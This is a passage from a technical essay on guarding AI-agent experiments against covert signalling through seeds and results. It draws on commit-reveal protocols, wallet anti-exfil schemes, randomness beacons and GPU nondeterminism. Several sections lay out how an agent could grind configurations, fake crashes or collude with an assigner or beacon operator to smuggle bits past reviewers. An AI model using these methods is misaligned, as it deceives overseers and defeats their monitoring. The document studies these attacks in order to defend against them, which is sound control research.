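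If both parties complete the protocol, only one of them has to be honest. If the assigner is honest, r could still be any of 2²⁵⁶ numbers when the agent settles on d, so the agent can't predict the seed for any configuration. If only the agent is honest, the assigner still fixed r before seeing d, so it can't aim for a particular seed unless it can guess the configuration. The agent can prevent such a guess by including a random number in the configuration. If both are dishonest, they can share r in advance and the protocol achieves nothing.

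Publishing d also opens a covert channel. Hashing is so fast that an agent could keep rewording a comment in its code until the first 32 bits of d encoded a message. To prevent this, the reviewer can mix a secret number s into the hash, so that d = H(s, configuration). The agent can't control the hash without knowing s. The reviewer must also commit to s in step 1, or they could try different values of s until they got a seed they liked. They can later show s and the configuration to an auditor without publishing either.

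### When a trusted assigner is enough

The commitment to r protects outsiders from the assigner. If everyone who relies on the result trusts the assigner, it can draw a random seed after the freeze and hand it out without any hashes, and the agent still can't predict the seed. A lab that tests its own agents can usually trust the assigner, as long as the assigner isn't another AI system that might cooperate with the agent. Commitments become useful when a regulator or another lab relies on the result, or when the assigner would benefit from a good result.

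Researchers who verify how models were trained use similar rules. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe how a trainer who falsely claims to have produced a model from permitted data could pick "random" starting weights that already lie close to the finished model. Statistical checks are too loose to prevent this, so Choi and colleagues have the trainer verifiably commit to the seed before training.

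In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the trainer commits to the data and the starting weights, and a shared seed then determines the training batches. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the latest block of a blockchain. Someone who submits a task they have secretly solved in advance must train again with the new seed, because their earlier model would fail verification.

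In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every training step in a signed log that the trainer can extend but not rewrite. A hash identifies the declared training code, the verifier knows the initial state, and the system replays a random sample of steps. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. A log like this can show that one run followed its declared code, but an agent could make 16 such runs and export only one, so the reviewer still has to number the runs.

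### Hardware wallets and the anti-exfil protocol

Some Bitcoin wallets already use a commit-reveal protocol to close a very similar channel. A hardware wallet is a device that stores a user's secret keys and signs transactions, which a host computer then sends to a public blockchain. *Anti-Exfil*, by Poelstra and Nick, considers a malicious wallet with an honest host. The wallet corresponds to the agent, the host to the reviewer, and anyone who reads the blockchain to the receiver.

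Every signature depends on a nonce that the wallet chooses. In the talk *Anti-exfiltration*, Poelstra (2023) described a signature as an equation with two unknowns, the secret key and the nonce. An attacker who can predict the nonce can solve for the key. The wallet can also leak its secrets by trying nonces until each signature contains a byte or two of the master seed from which it derives its keys. According to Poelstra and Nick, an attacker then needs a few hundred signatures to recover the seed.

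Many wallets follow the RFC 6979 standard and compute the nonce by hashing the key and the message. The standard determines the nonce, but only someone with the secret key can check that the wallet computed it correctly. Wuille (2020), in *Overview of anti-covert-channel signing techniques*, shows that a wallet could replace the key in the hash with a secret it shares with an attacker, and the host couldn't tell the difference. A rule for how an agent derives its seed is equally useless if nobody can check which seed the program used.

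An owner can test a deterministic wallet by loading a known key and comparing the wallet's signatures with the expected ones. But this doesn't work if the wallet mixes fresh randomness into its nonces, as O'Connor (2020) noted in the mailing-list discussion of Wuille's overview. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a nonce is correct without revealing the key, but Poelstra says such proofs are still impractical on hardware wallets, and they need nonces of their own.

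The anti-exfil protocol instead makes the wallet combine its nonce with randomness from the host.

1. The host picks a random number b and sends the wallet its hash.
2. The wallet picks a nonce u, using the hash of b as one of the inputs, and sends the host the public value U = u·G. G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and nobody can feasibly work back from U to u.
3. The host sends b.
4. The wallet signs with the nonce u + H(U, b). The host checks that the signature contains U + H(U, b)·G, which it can calculate from U and b.

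The wallet has to send U before it sees b. Otherwise it could try different values of u until the final nonce encoded part of the key. Wuille says that encoding n bits this way would take 2ⁿ attempts, the same number as seed grinding.

The host has to send the hash of b before it sees U, because the protocol must also protect an honest wallet from a malicious host. Without the hash, the host could obtain three signatures with the same u and different values of b, and solve for the secret key. Since the wallet uses the hash to compute u, a different b leads to a different u. Afterwards, the host discards b so that nobody can undo the change to the nonce.

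In an experiment, r corresponds to b and the frozen configuration corresponds to U. But an agent has no secret key to protect from the reviewer, so a trusted assigner can skip the first commitment. Checking is also much harder. The host can confirm with one quick calculation that the wallet used b, but a reviewer may have to repeat the whole run to confirm that the program used the assigned seed.

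BitBox released the protocol for its BitBox02 wallet in January 2021, and Blockstream added it to its Jade wallet. Atlas21's *Dark Skippy*, an article about a key-stealing attack disclosed in 2024, reported that these were still the only two wallets with anti-exfil. Wuille knew of no security proof for any of the schemes he compared. *Schnorr sign-to-contract and anti-exfil* (benma, 2022), a proposal to extend anti-exfil to a newer type of signature, was still open in July 2026. One maintainer had asked for a full specification and a discussion of how to argue that the scheme is secure.

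The protocol also covers only signing. Tim Ruffing, whose objection O'Connor was answering, pointed out that a malicious wallet could generate its keys from a secret known to the manufacturer. An agent with an assigned training seed could similarly leak information through the plot's seed if it still controls that seed.

### Calling an unwanted result a crash

Blum pointed out in a footnote that Alice might see that she has lost and claim that Bob's guess never arrived. His remedy was a judge who collects the signed messages and makes the parties finish. Moran, Naor and Segev note in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* that Blum's protocol guarantees an unbiased coin only if the cheater doesn't quit early.

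In the ten-minute experiment, an agent could see that the accuracy has the wrong label, stop the job and report that it ran out of memory. Cryptographers call this selective abort. If the reviewer responds by drawing a new seed, the agent gets another attempt. Keeping the agent away from the running job doesn't prevent this, because the frozen program can check its own result and exit with an error. On average, a 4-bit message would take 15 crashes and a yes-or-no message would take one.

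Some aborts take almost no computing time. If the exported artifact includes the list of test images, the program can inspect the shuffle in the first second and quit before training. This would look like an ordinary startup error to the reviewer.

A malicious wallet can do the same by faking a failure whenever the final nonce doesn't encode the data it is leaking. Wuille calculates that a wallet that fails 255 times out of 256 can put 8 bits into each signature it completes. Poelstra and Nick's remedy is to let the host restart only with the same b. The final nonce then stays the same, so the wallet gains nothing by failing. If the wallet still refuses to sign, the host must warn the user and not try again with a fresh b.

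A user might still start over with a slightly different transaction or a new device, which gives the attacker another chance. Poelstra and Nick estimate that leaking a key this way would take more than about 40 failures, all visible to the user. libwally's *Anti-Exfil Protocol*, the documentation for a wallet software library, puts the number at more than 100, based on what was known in 2020. It recommends that users consider changing vendors after about 20 failures over the life of their keys. Failures still add up if the user replaces the device but keeps the keys.

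Reviewers can copy the restart rule but not the threshold, because an attacker needs a lot of information to reconstruct a key, while an agent's message may need only 3 bits. Sending 3 bits takes seven crashes on average.

### Cleve's limit on fair coin flipping

A longer exchange of messages can't remove the problem entirely. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in any two-party coin-flipping protocol, at least one party can bias the other's coin just by quitting at the right moment. If the protocol has m rounds and honest parties always agree on the outcome, the probability of heads or tails can be pushed away from one half by at least

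1/(8m + 2).

In a ten-round protocol this is 1/82, so a cheater can raise the chance of a preferred outcome from 50% to at least 51.2%.

The proof looks at what each party would output if the other quit. Call this its default.

1. Before the parties exchange any messages, their defaults are independent of each other.
2. After the last message, the defaults always agree.
3. The agreement must therefore develop during the exchange, so at some point one party's default already predicts the outcome better than the other's does.
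4. A cheater at that point can look at its own default. If it likes the value, it continues for one more round before quitting. Otherwise, it quits immediately and leaves the other party with an older default.

Cleve defined 4m + 1 cheating strategies, nearly all of this kind, and showed that their average bias is at least 1/(8m + 2), so at least one of them must achieve a bias at least that large.

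Moran and colleagues later constructed an m-round protocol whose bias is at most about 1/(4m), so extra rounds reduce the bias but can't eliminate it. Repeating Blum's protocol and taking the majority result is simpler, but its bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

Cleve's theorem assumes that the honest party must produce a coin even after the other quits, but a reviewer can export nothing. The theorem also doesn't specify which party can cheat, which matters a great deal for experiments. In the protocol above, the agent hands over its whole configuration before the assigner reveals r, so the assigner can finish the experiment without the agent, much as Blum's judge would enforce completion.

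This leaves the assigner as the party who can abort. A dishonest assigner could calculate the seed, run the experiment in private and claim to have lost r if the result was disappointing. The commitment prevents the assigner from changing r but can't force the assigner to reveal it.

Cleve showed that the limit also applies to larger groups when half the members are faulty, but Moran and colleagues note that a group with an honest majority can flip a completely fair coin. In many blockchain protocols, each participant commits to a number, and the protocol combines all the revealed numbers. The last participant to reveal knows the others' numbers and can choose whether to reveal their own. Ethereum's RANDAO has the same weakness. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) randomises the reveal order so that participants can't choose to go last. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery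 Systems* (2026) lets a draw proceed without every reveal and adds a value that nobody knows until the deadline.

### Rules for retries

After a crash, the reviewer should rerun the same configuration with the same seed. On a deterministic machine, the rerun gives the result the first run would have given, so the agent gains nothing by causing a crash. On a GPU, the rerun may give a slightly different accuracy and therefore different bits, so the reviewer should count it as another attempt. Resuming from a saved checkpoint leaves less of the run to vary.

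If the run keeps crashing at the same point, the configuration probably contains a bug. Fixing the bug produces a new configuration, which needs a new r and counts as a new submission. The reviewer, not the agent, should decide when to restart, and should use the machine's own records to tell a power failure from a program that stopped itself.

The reviewer should count failures across all of an agent's experiments. The count shouldn't restart when a new copy of the agent takes over, because the copies may share a key. If 2% of honest runs crash, the reviewer would expect one crash in 50 runs and would see five or more only about 0.3% of the time. An agent that tried to send one bit in each of 50 results would have to crash about 25 first attempts.

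Failures should appear in the exported report so that readers know how many results are missing, but an agent that can cause failures can use them to send a message. If a table lists 20 runs and up to two may fail, there are 211 possible patterns of missing results, enough for 7.7 bits. Reporting just the total number of failures reduces this to three possibilities, or 1.6 bits, but only if the individual results stay inside the environment. The reviewer should replace error messages with a few fixed codes, since the agent could write anything in them.

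Some retries will still need a fresh seed. If the reviewer allows at most R such retries, the agent can see up to R + 1 results, so the N/2^k bound limits a reliable message to log₂(R + 1) bits.

| Fresh-seed retries allowed (R) | Limit in bits | Chance of delivering 1 bit | Chance of delivering 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% | 12% |
| 3 | 2 | 94% | 23% |
| 7 | 3 | 99.6% | 40% |
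| 15 | 4 | over 99.9% | 64% |

The cap should apply to a whole project, because small allowances add up. If each result is allowed two attempts, the receiver can learn at most about 0.28 bits per result on average, or about 14 bits over 50 results.

An honest agent needs few retries. If crashes are independent and affect 2% of runs, a run and its first retry will both crash in 1 of 2,500 cases, and the run and two retries will all crash in 1 of 125,000. A reviewer can therefore set the retry limit R to 1 or 2 for a single experiment. Once the agent has used up its retries, the reviewer should export the experiment as failed and not assign another seed.

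## Public randomness beacons as a source of seeds

In the commit-reveal protocol, a dishonest assigner can still abort by claiming to have lost the random number. A randomness beacon, a public service that issues a new random value at set times, removes this option. If a lab has agreed to use the value for noon on Tuesday, it can't stop that value from being published.

### What a beacon has to provide

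A beacon needs four properties to be a good source of seeds:

- Unpredictability: nobody can learn a value before its time. Otherwise an agent could rehearse with the coming seed.
- Resistance to bias: nobody can steer a value, including the people who run the beacon.
- Public verifiability: anyone can check, even years later, which value the beacon issued for a given time.
- A fixed schedule: a lab can name the value it will use before that value exists.

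The documentation of drand, one of the three beacons described below, adds that several independent parties should produce the values together. How a beacon generates its values determines whom its users have to trust.

### The NIST beacon

The US standards agency NIST publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Its software combines the output of at least two random number generators and puts the result in a record called a pulse, along with the time, the hash of the previous pulse and a digital signature. Users take a hash of the whole record as their random value. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) specifies this format, which is designed so that nobody can change an old pulse without breaking the links to later ones. An auditor can connect two pulses from 50 years apart by checking fewer than 200 pulses in between.

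These checks prove what NIST published, but not that it was random, so users have to trust NIST. Kelsey and colleagues describe malicious software that fills each pulse by encrypting a counter with a secret key. The numbers would look random, but an outsider with the key could predict them. The same software could encrypt NIST's internal data and publish it as randomness, much as an agent can write a message into a printed seed.

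NIST still labels the beacon a beta version and "work in progress" on a page last updated in February 2025, and the 2019 reference remains a draft.

### drand and threshold signatures

drand divides the trust among the members of a consortium, the League of Entropy. Together they hold one signing key, but no member knows it. The method, as drand's *Cryptography* explains, relies on the fact that any t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1, while fewer points reveal nothing about its value at zero. The value at zero is the key, and each member holds one point. No central dealer hands out the points, since a dealer would know the key. Instead, every member deals shares of a secret of its own, and the members add up the shares they receive.

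The members then produce each value in three steps:

1. Each member signs the number of the current round with its share of the key.
2. Anyone can combine t of these partial signatures into the group's full signature and check it against the group's public key.
3. The random value is the hash of the full signature.

drand's signature scheme allows only one valid signature for each key and message, and the result is the same whichever t members contribute. A member who refuses to sign therefore can't change the value. In a simple commit-reveal beacon, as Lee and Gee point out, the last participant to reveal does have that power.

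drand's quicknet network issues a value every 3 seconds. When Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, announced it, the threshold was 12 of 22 members. Eleven members could have stopped the beacon, but they couldn't have seen the value they were suppressing. Twelve could have secretly reconstructed the key and computed every future value. Even they couldn't have changed one, because the key and the round number determine them all.

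drand appears to be in regular operation in 2026. The League of Entropy has scheduled maintenance and renewal of the key shares for every quarter of the year. Cloudflare's *Future of drand*, updated in August 2026, calls the network production-ready and lists protection against quantum computers as future work.

### CURBy and the Bell test

The University of Colorado's beacon, CURBy, offers physical evidence that its numbers were unpredictable. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*. A laser at NIST creates pairs of entangled photons, and two stations about 110 metres apart each measure one photon of every pair. Each station chooses its measurement setting at random while the photons are in flight, and records its result before light could carry the other station's choice to it. In this procedure, called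 a Bell test, strong enough correlations between the two sets of results show that nothing fixed the results in advance.

Fifteen million such trials take about a minute. The raw results are unpredictable but very uneven, so software at the university condenses them into 512 nearly uniform bits. This step needs a second random input from an independent source. CURBy uses drand's next value, and the university publicly commits to that choice and to the raw data before the value exists.

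Users still have to trust the devices that choose the settings and record the results, as well as the measurements of time and distance. In its first 40 days, CURBy completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts and issued 186 values a day on average. It doesn't keep a fixed schedule because the detectors need a daily cooling cycle, and a request made during that break took about seven hours. A companion beacon, CURBy-RNG, publishes every 60 seconds and mixes in the quantum values.

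### Deriving the seed

A beacon value can take the place of the assigner's random number in the commit-reveal protocol. The seed for run number i is then

seed(i) = H(b_T, d, i),

where b_T is the beacon value for a time T set in advance and d is the commitment to the frozen configuration. Kelsey and colleagues recommend a very similar construction for public audits. Filecoin, a blockchain for data storage, also hashes drand values with a tag for the purpose of each random number. A lab could use such tags to give training, bootstrap intervals and plot jitter separate seeds.

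Without b_T, the agent could calculate the seed for any configuration and grind over configurations.

Including d gives every experiment its own seeds and ties them to one configuration. If someone substitutes another configuration after time T, its seeds will be different. But someone could still try many new configurations after T and claim that the best one was the original, so the lab has to publish d, or a hash that covers it, before T.

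As in the commit-reveal protocol, d should also contain a secret number s that the reviewer picks at random for each configuration. This protects the experiment if the beacon fails. Suppose twelve drand members gave their key to an agent before it entered the sealed environment. The agent could compute every future beacon value, but it couldn't compute its own seeds without s. Publishing d before T binds the reviewer to s as well, so s needs no separate commitment.

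The run number i gives repeated runs different seeds. The reviewer should number the runs 1, 2, 3 and so on, because an agent that could pick its own run numbers could search for one that gives a useful seed. A rerun after a crash keeps the number of the crashed run.

Anyone who knows b_T, d and i can calculate the seed, so seeds derived this way are unsuitable for generating privacy noise. NIST also warns users not to use beacon values as secret keys.

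### Choosing which value to use

A lab that specifies its beacon value only after the values are published can choose among many. NIST publishes 1,440 values a day, so the choice of one value from a day's output can encode 10.5 bits. Quicknet publishes 28,800 a day, which allows 14.8 bits.

Kelsey and colleagues want users to write a statement beforehand that names the beacon, the exact time, the program that will use the value and the procedure to follow if the value is missing. If a user can't publish the statement or its hash in advance, they recommend the value for noon UTC, preferably on the first of the month. Someone who always uses the default time is less likely to have compared several values and picked a favorable one.

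A lab that commits to a future beacon value as its seed needs a rule for what to do if that value is missing. The League of Entropy launched a network called fastnet in March 2023, found that its signatures didn't follow the standard, and launched quicknet that August to replace it. A lab that had named a later fastnet value would have needed a fallback. "Use the next value" is a reasonable rule if a value counts as missing only when it is absent from the public record. If the lab's word is enough, the lab can report a failed download whenever it dislikes a seed.

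A lab can also combine beacons to avoid depending on one operator. Simply hashing two values together is risky, because the operator who publishes last may be able to choose a value after seeing the other. In the NIST format, each pulse contains a commitment to a random number that the next pulse reveals. Kelsey and colleagues' procedure takes a pulse from each beacon and then uses the numbers revealed a minute later. One honest beacon is enough to keep the result unpredictable, though a dishonest operator can still spoil the combination by withholding the second pulse.

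### Grinding a beacon

People who operate or contribute to a beacon may be able to grind its values. Kelsey and colleagues consider malicious software inside a beacon whose signing hardware can make about a million signatures a minute. The software could prepare a million versions of the next pulse and choose which to publish, which would give it control over about 20 bits. If it produced a day's worth of pulses ahead of time, it could spend that day on a single pulse and control about 10 more bits. Hardware that limits the rate of signatures would reduce the number of bits the software could control.

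Such an operator could help an agent by agreeing with it on a 32-bit seed in advance. The agent tries configurations with that seed until a result encodes its message, then freezes the configuration. Once d is public, the operator tries different pulses until the formula gives the agreed seed. At a million tries a minute, this takes nearly three days on average. With a 64-bit seed, it would take tens of millions of years. The lab can also keep d private until after time T and publish only a hash that covers it.

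### Withholding a contribution in Ethereum

The Ethereum blockchain's random value, RANDAO, is easier to influence because many people contribute to it and any of them can decline. Ethereum selects participants to add blocks in proportion to their stake, the money they have locked up. Each selected participant has a 12-second slot, and 32 slots make an epoch. To add a block, a participant signs the epoch's number, and the software mixes a hash of the signature into the running value. The participant can't choose the signature but can skip the slot, which leaves the value unchanged and forfeits the block's reward.

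Someone who controls the last two slots of an epoch can calculate four possible final values and choose one by including both contributions, only the first, only the second, or neither. Someone who controls the last k slots can choose among 2^k values. The table shows how often a participant with 20% of the stake would have each opportunity if Ethereum drew each slot's proposer independently.

| Final slots controlled | Values to choose from | Bits | Share of epochs |
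|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | at least 2 | 1 or more | 20% |
| At least 2 | at least 4 | 2 or more | 4% |
| At least 3 | at least 8 | 3 or more | 0.8% |
| At least 4 | at least 16 | 4 or more | 0.16% |

Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated how much a manipulator could gain by using this choice to win more slots in later epochs. The best strategy raises a 5% staker's share of slots to 5.048%, a 10% staker's to 10.19% and a 20% staker's to 20.68%. A 25% staker gains 4.09% over honest play, compared with 2.99% for a simpler strategy in earlier work.

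The small size of these gains doesn't make RANDAO a good source of seeds, because they are long-run averages for someone who wants to add more blocks. Someone who wants to influence one important experiment needs to control the final slot of only one epoch, and can then choose between two possible seeds by publishing or withholding that block.

In 2025, researchers described another attack, in which the manipulator forks an honest participant's block out of the chain instead of withholding a block. They found no significant traces of such manipulation on the live network.

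Many blockchains also use the random value from one epoch to produce the next, so a manipulator can build on earlier successes. *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons* (2025), presented at Asiacrypt, analyses this with a measure called grinding capacity, roughly the amount of grinding a beacon allows when it starts from a uniformly random value. If high capacities are rare enough, every later output is guaranteed to have at least a certain min-entropy, up to a small error. For the beacon in Ouroboros Praos, a protocol that also selects participants by stake, the proof covers adversaries with up to about 12% of the stake, however much computing power they have.

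A min-entropy guarantee protects better against prediction than against selection. Choosing among N values lowers the min-entropy by at most log₂ N bits. A 512-bit value that has lost 20 bits this way is still practically impossible to guess, but someone may have picked it from about a million candidates. The N/2^k bound requires N = 1 for a seed, and drand comes closer to that because its members can't choose among values.

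### Importing values into a sealed site

An agent's environment can't be connected to the internet just to download a beacon value, but a one-way link that lets data enter but not leave can deliver it. A quicknet signature is only 48 bytes, so a person could even carry it in on paper as 96 hexadecimal digits. A machine inside needs only the group's public key to check the signature, and the lab must store that key where the agent can't replace it. The machine can also check NIST pulses offline.

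The timing needs more care. If the agent could request the latest value whenever it liked, it could keep asking until it received one whose shuffle or jitter suited its message. Any request that left the site would also be a message in its own right, because the agent could pick one of 28,800 moments in the day to send it. A fixed daily routine avoids both problems:

1. At 11:00, the reviewer closes the list of frozen configurations and publishes a single hash that covers the list and a fresh secret number. The reviewer does this every day, even when the list is empty, so that the agent can't signal by submitting something or holding it back.
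2. At noon, a machine outside the site downloads the value for 12:00, checks it and sends it through the one-way link.
3. A trusted machine inside checks the value again, computes the seeds and starts the runs.

Outsiders can compare the 11:00 hash with the day's commitments only after the reviewer releases them, after noon. A match proves that the configurations came before the beacon value, which can't exist before its scheduled time. *future drand*, a software project built on drand, uses this property of beacon values to detect a clock that is running late. A sealed site can do the same if it doesn't trust its own clock.

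Under this routine, a configuration that misses the 11:00 deadline by five minutes has to wait about 25 hours for its seed. Hourly batches would shorten the wait but would require more imports and more published hashes.

### Dice and local generators

Instead of using a beacon, a reviewer could roll dice or use a hardware random number generator after the freeze. This stops the agent from sending messages just as well as a beacon does. The agent can't predict the roll, the site doesn't need to import anything, and no distant operator can leak the value in advance. But an outsider can't tell whether the reviewer used the first roll or rolled sixteen times and picked one.

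Election officials solve this problem by rolling dice in public. Colorado's officials use ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit seed, which determines which ballots auditors compare with the electronic count. Twenty digits give 10²⁰ possibilities, or about 66 bits. The list of ballots has to be final before the roll, or someone could arrange it to suit the seed. A lab could hold one public roll a day and use the resulting number in place of b_T in the formula.

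Rolling dice in public convinces the people who watch, but someone who checks the result five years later has to rely on witnesses or a recording. Anyone can check a beacon's signature at any time. The NIST beacon grew partly out of this need. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, the cryptographer Ron Rivest suggested that public randomness could help in auditing voting machines. In Kelsey and colleagues' worked example of an election audit, officials commit to a map of precincts and a selection program, which then uses the noon pulse to select 16 precincts for a hand count. NIST hopes that beacons will protect auditors from accusations of bias and keep the people they audit from knowing the selection in advance.

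A beacon involves daily imports and delays, so, like commitments, it is worth using mainly when outsiders have to verify the assignment. Even then, the reviewer should keep the dice or hardware generator, which can supply the secret number s.

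## Why the same seed gives different results on GPUs

An assigned seed leaves the agent with one permitted result only if the same seed and configuration always produce the same result. On GPUs they often don't, because GPUs round numbers as they calculate and don't always add them in the same order.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural networks calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds this to 1,230. Adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

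Real formats keep more digits or work in binary, but the effect is the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers that should add up to zero. Shuffling and adding them 10,000 times produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A neural network computes a huge number of sums, many with thousands of terms. A GPU divides each large calculation among many small processors. When several processors share one sum, they add up parts of it and then combine the parts, so how the GPU divides the work can change the last digits of the result.

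### What changes the order

GPU software runs kernels, programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Some kernels let every processor add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. These kernels use an atomic operation, which ensures that no part gets lost but doesn't fix the order in which the parts are added. The processors finish in a slightly different order each time, so the same kernel can give different results for identical inputs.

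Most kernels no longer need atomic operations, because combining the parts in a fixed order is only slightly slower. An important exception in language models, according to Thinking Machines Lab, is the standard kernel for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to others. During training, this kernel uses atomic additions to calculate how to adjust the weights. A common alternative avoids them but does 40% more arithmetic.

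Results also depend on which kernel the software chooses. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that GPU libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication and choose one according to the GPU and the size of the matrices. Some software times several candidates at run time and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on three types of GPU, it chose the same kernel settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix sizes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for 1 of the 9, because candidates with nearly equal speeds changed rank. Restarting a program can therefore change its arithmetic even if every kernel it might choose is deterministic.

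Different generations of GPU also round intermediate results differently inside their matrix-multiplication circuits, in ways the manufacturer doesn't officially document. Even the random numbers can differ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) tested one of PyTorch's random functions with the same seed on five types of GPU. All five gave identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but at 40,961 an older GPU's output differed from the rest. PyTorch's guidance, as summarized in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), is that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform and software release, but generally not across GPU designs or software versions.

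Models that run on several GPUs have further sources of variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) lists communication between GPUs, synchronisation and the way the software divides the model. Two GPUs can combine their partial sums only as a + b or b + a, which are equal even in floating point. With three or more, the order of addition can change the result.

Low precision makes all these differences larger. Language models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. At temperature 0, a rounding difference changes the text only when the two most likely next words are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that at roughly 1% of positions, the most likely word was less than about 10% more likely than the second. Under BF16, moving to a different GPU typically shifted the ratio between the two words' probabilities by about 6%. A long answer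 has many such near-ties, and after one word changes, the rest of the answer can change too.

Calculating with 32-bit numbers made changes much rarer but didn't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of words at risk of changing falls in proportion to the rounding error, so the changes stop only when the calculations agree exactly.

### Batch size in language-model serving

Thinking Machines Lab argues that nondeterminism in a language model that is only generating text does not come from processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as engineers often assume, since the model's calculations normally involve no atomic additions. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. But the result for one row of a matrix changed when the GPU calculated that row alone instead of together with 2,047 others.

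A server usually processes several users' requests as a batch. With a large batch, each processor can handle whole sums. With a small batch, some processors would sit idle, so the kernel splits individual sums among several of them, which changes the order of addition. The batch size depends on how busy the server is. If exactly the same set of requests arrived again, the server would give the same answers, but a single user can't see or control what other people send.

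To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. There were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times, which gives a min-entropy of about 3.7 bits. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

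Batch-invariant kernels prevent these differences by adding the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, this means using one kernel configuration for every size, which ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Attention is harder because the sums grow with the length of the text and usually have to be split. Standard software chooses the number of pieces to suit the current load, for example splitting a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each piece, giving three pieces of 256 and one of 232 regardless of load.

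With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model that generated 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. A version with an improved attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software, though the company had put little effort into optimising it.

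SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, soon adopted the same approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with SGLang's two faster attention kernels, with individual workloads ranging from 24% to 46%. With a third kernel, the slowdown was 45–55%. The tests used different models and workloads from Thinking Machines Lab's, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. In one test, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

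SGLang can also reproduce answers at temperatures above 0. It derives the random numbers for each request from that request's seed, so other requests in the batch don't affect them. When LMSYS described the system, it was deterministic on one or two GPUs, but it still needed kernel changes to be deterministic with a model split across more.

Batch-invariant kernels don't make different GPUs produce the same output. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) ran the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on two GPUs of the same architecture with a batch-invariant server. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls, but accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. Accuracy can vary more on small, difficult benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Cooper and colleagues, found that a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of GPU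 type, GPU count and batch size.

Image generators behave similarly. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with fixed prompts and, where the model used one, a fixed seed. Repeating a run with the same batch on the same GPU reproduced every image exactly, but generating an image alone usually gave a different result from generating it in a batch. For one model, none of 100 images matched its batched counterpart. Another model was unaffected at two of the three precisions tested. Most of the changed images were just as good as the originals, so a reviewer would have no reason to prefer either version.

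### How small differences grow in training

Training is more sensitive than text generation because every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier twice with identical settings and no hardware variation. Before the second run, they changed one weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. The two models' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data and by 10.42 points after three. The models eventually reached 90.00% and 90.12%.

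Summers and Dinneen then made similar one-bit changes in many runs. The final accuracies varied roughly as much as they did with different seeds. Any rounding difference that reaches the weights could therefore have nearly the full effect of a new seed. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reproduced the one-bit result but found that it depends on training length.

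The timing of a disturbance also matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks deterministically and disturbed one network in each pair at a chosen point in training. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the two diverge, but the same change later had little effect. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although this varied between tasks, and further pre-training made some language models less stable.

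Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network only once, but GPU rounding can disturb it at every step, so GPU variation may still affect an experiment after the early phase. When Summers and Dinneen introduced continuing random variation only after the first 50 of 500 passes, the final spread was nearly as large as if the variation had been there from the start.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports the most detailed recent measurement, from repeatedly training a language model with 1 billion parameters from the same seed. In short test runs on the same machine, most weights differed after the first step, by a few parts per million overall, and the difference grew to about 2% after 100 steps. Two complete runs with the same seed, data order and hardware type ended 93.5% as far apart as runs with different seeds.

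The repeated models were still about equally good. After step 10,000, their prediction error on unseen text stayed within 0.011 of the average for three models with different seeds, and those three differed from that average by up to 0.0083. Two same-seed runs would therefore look almost unrelated by their final weights, even though their overall quality would barely differ.

### Same seed and different seeds compared

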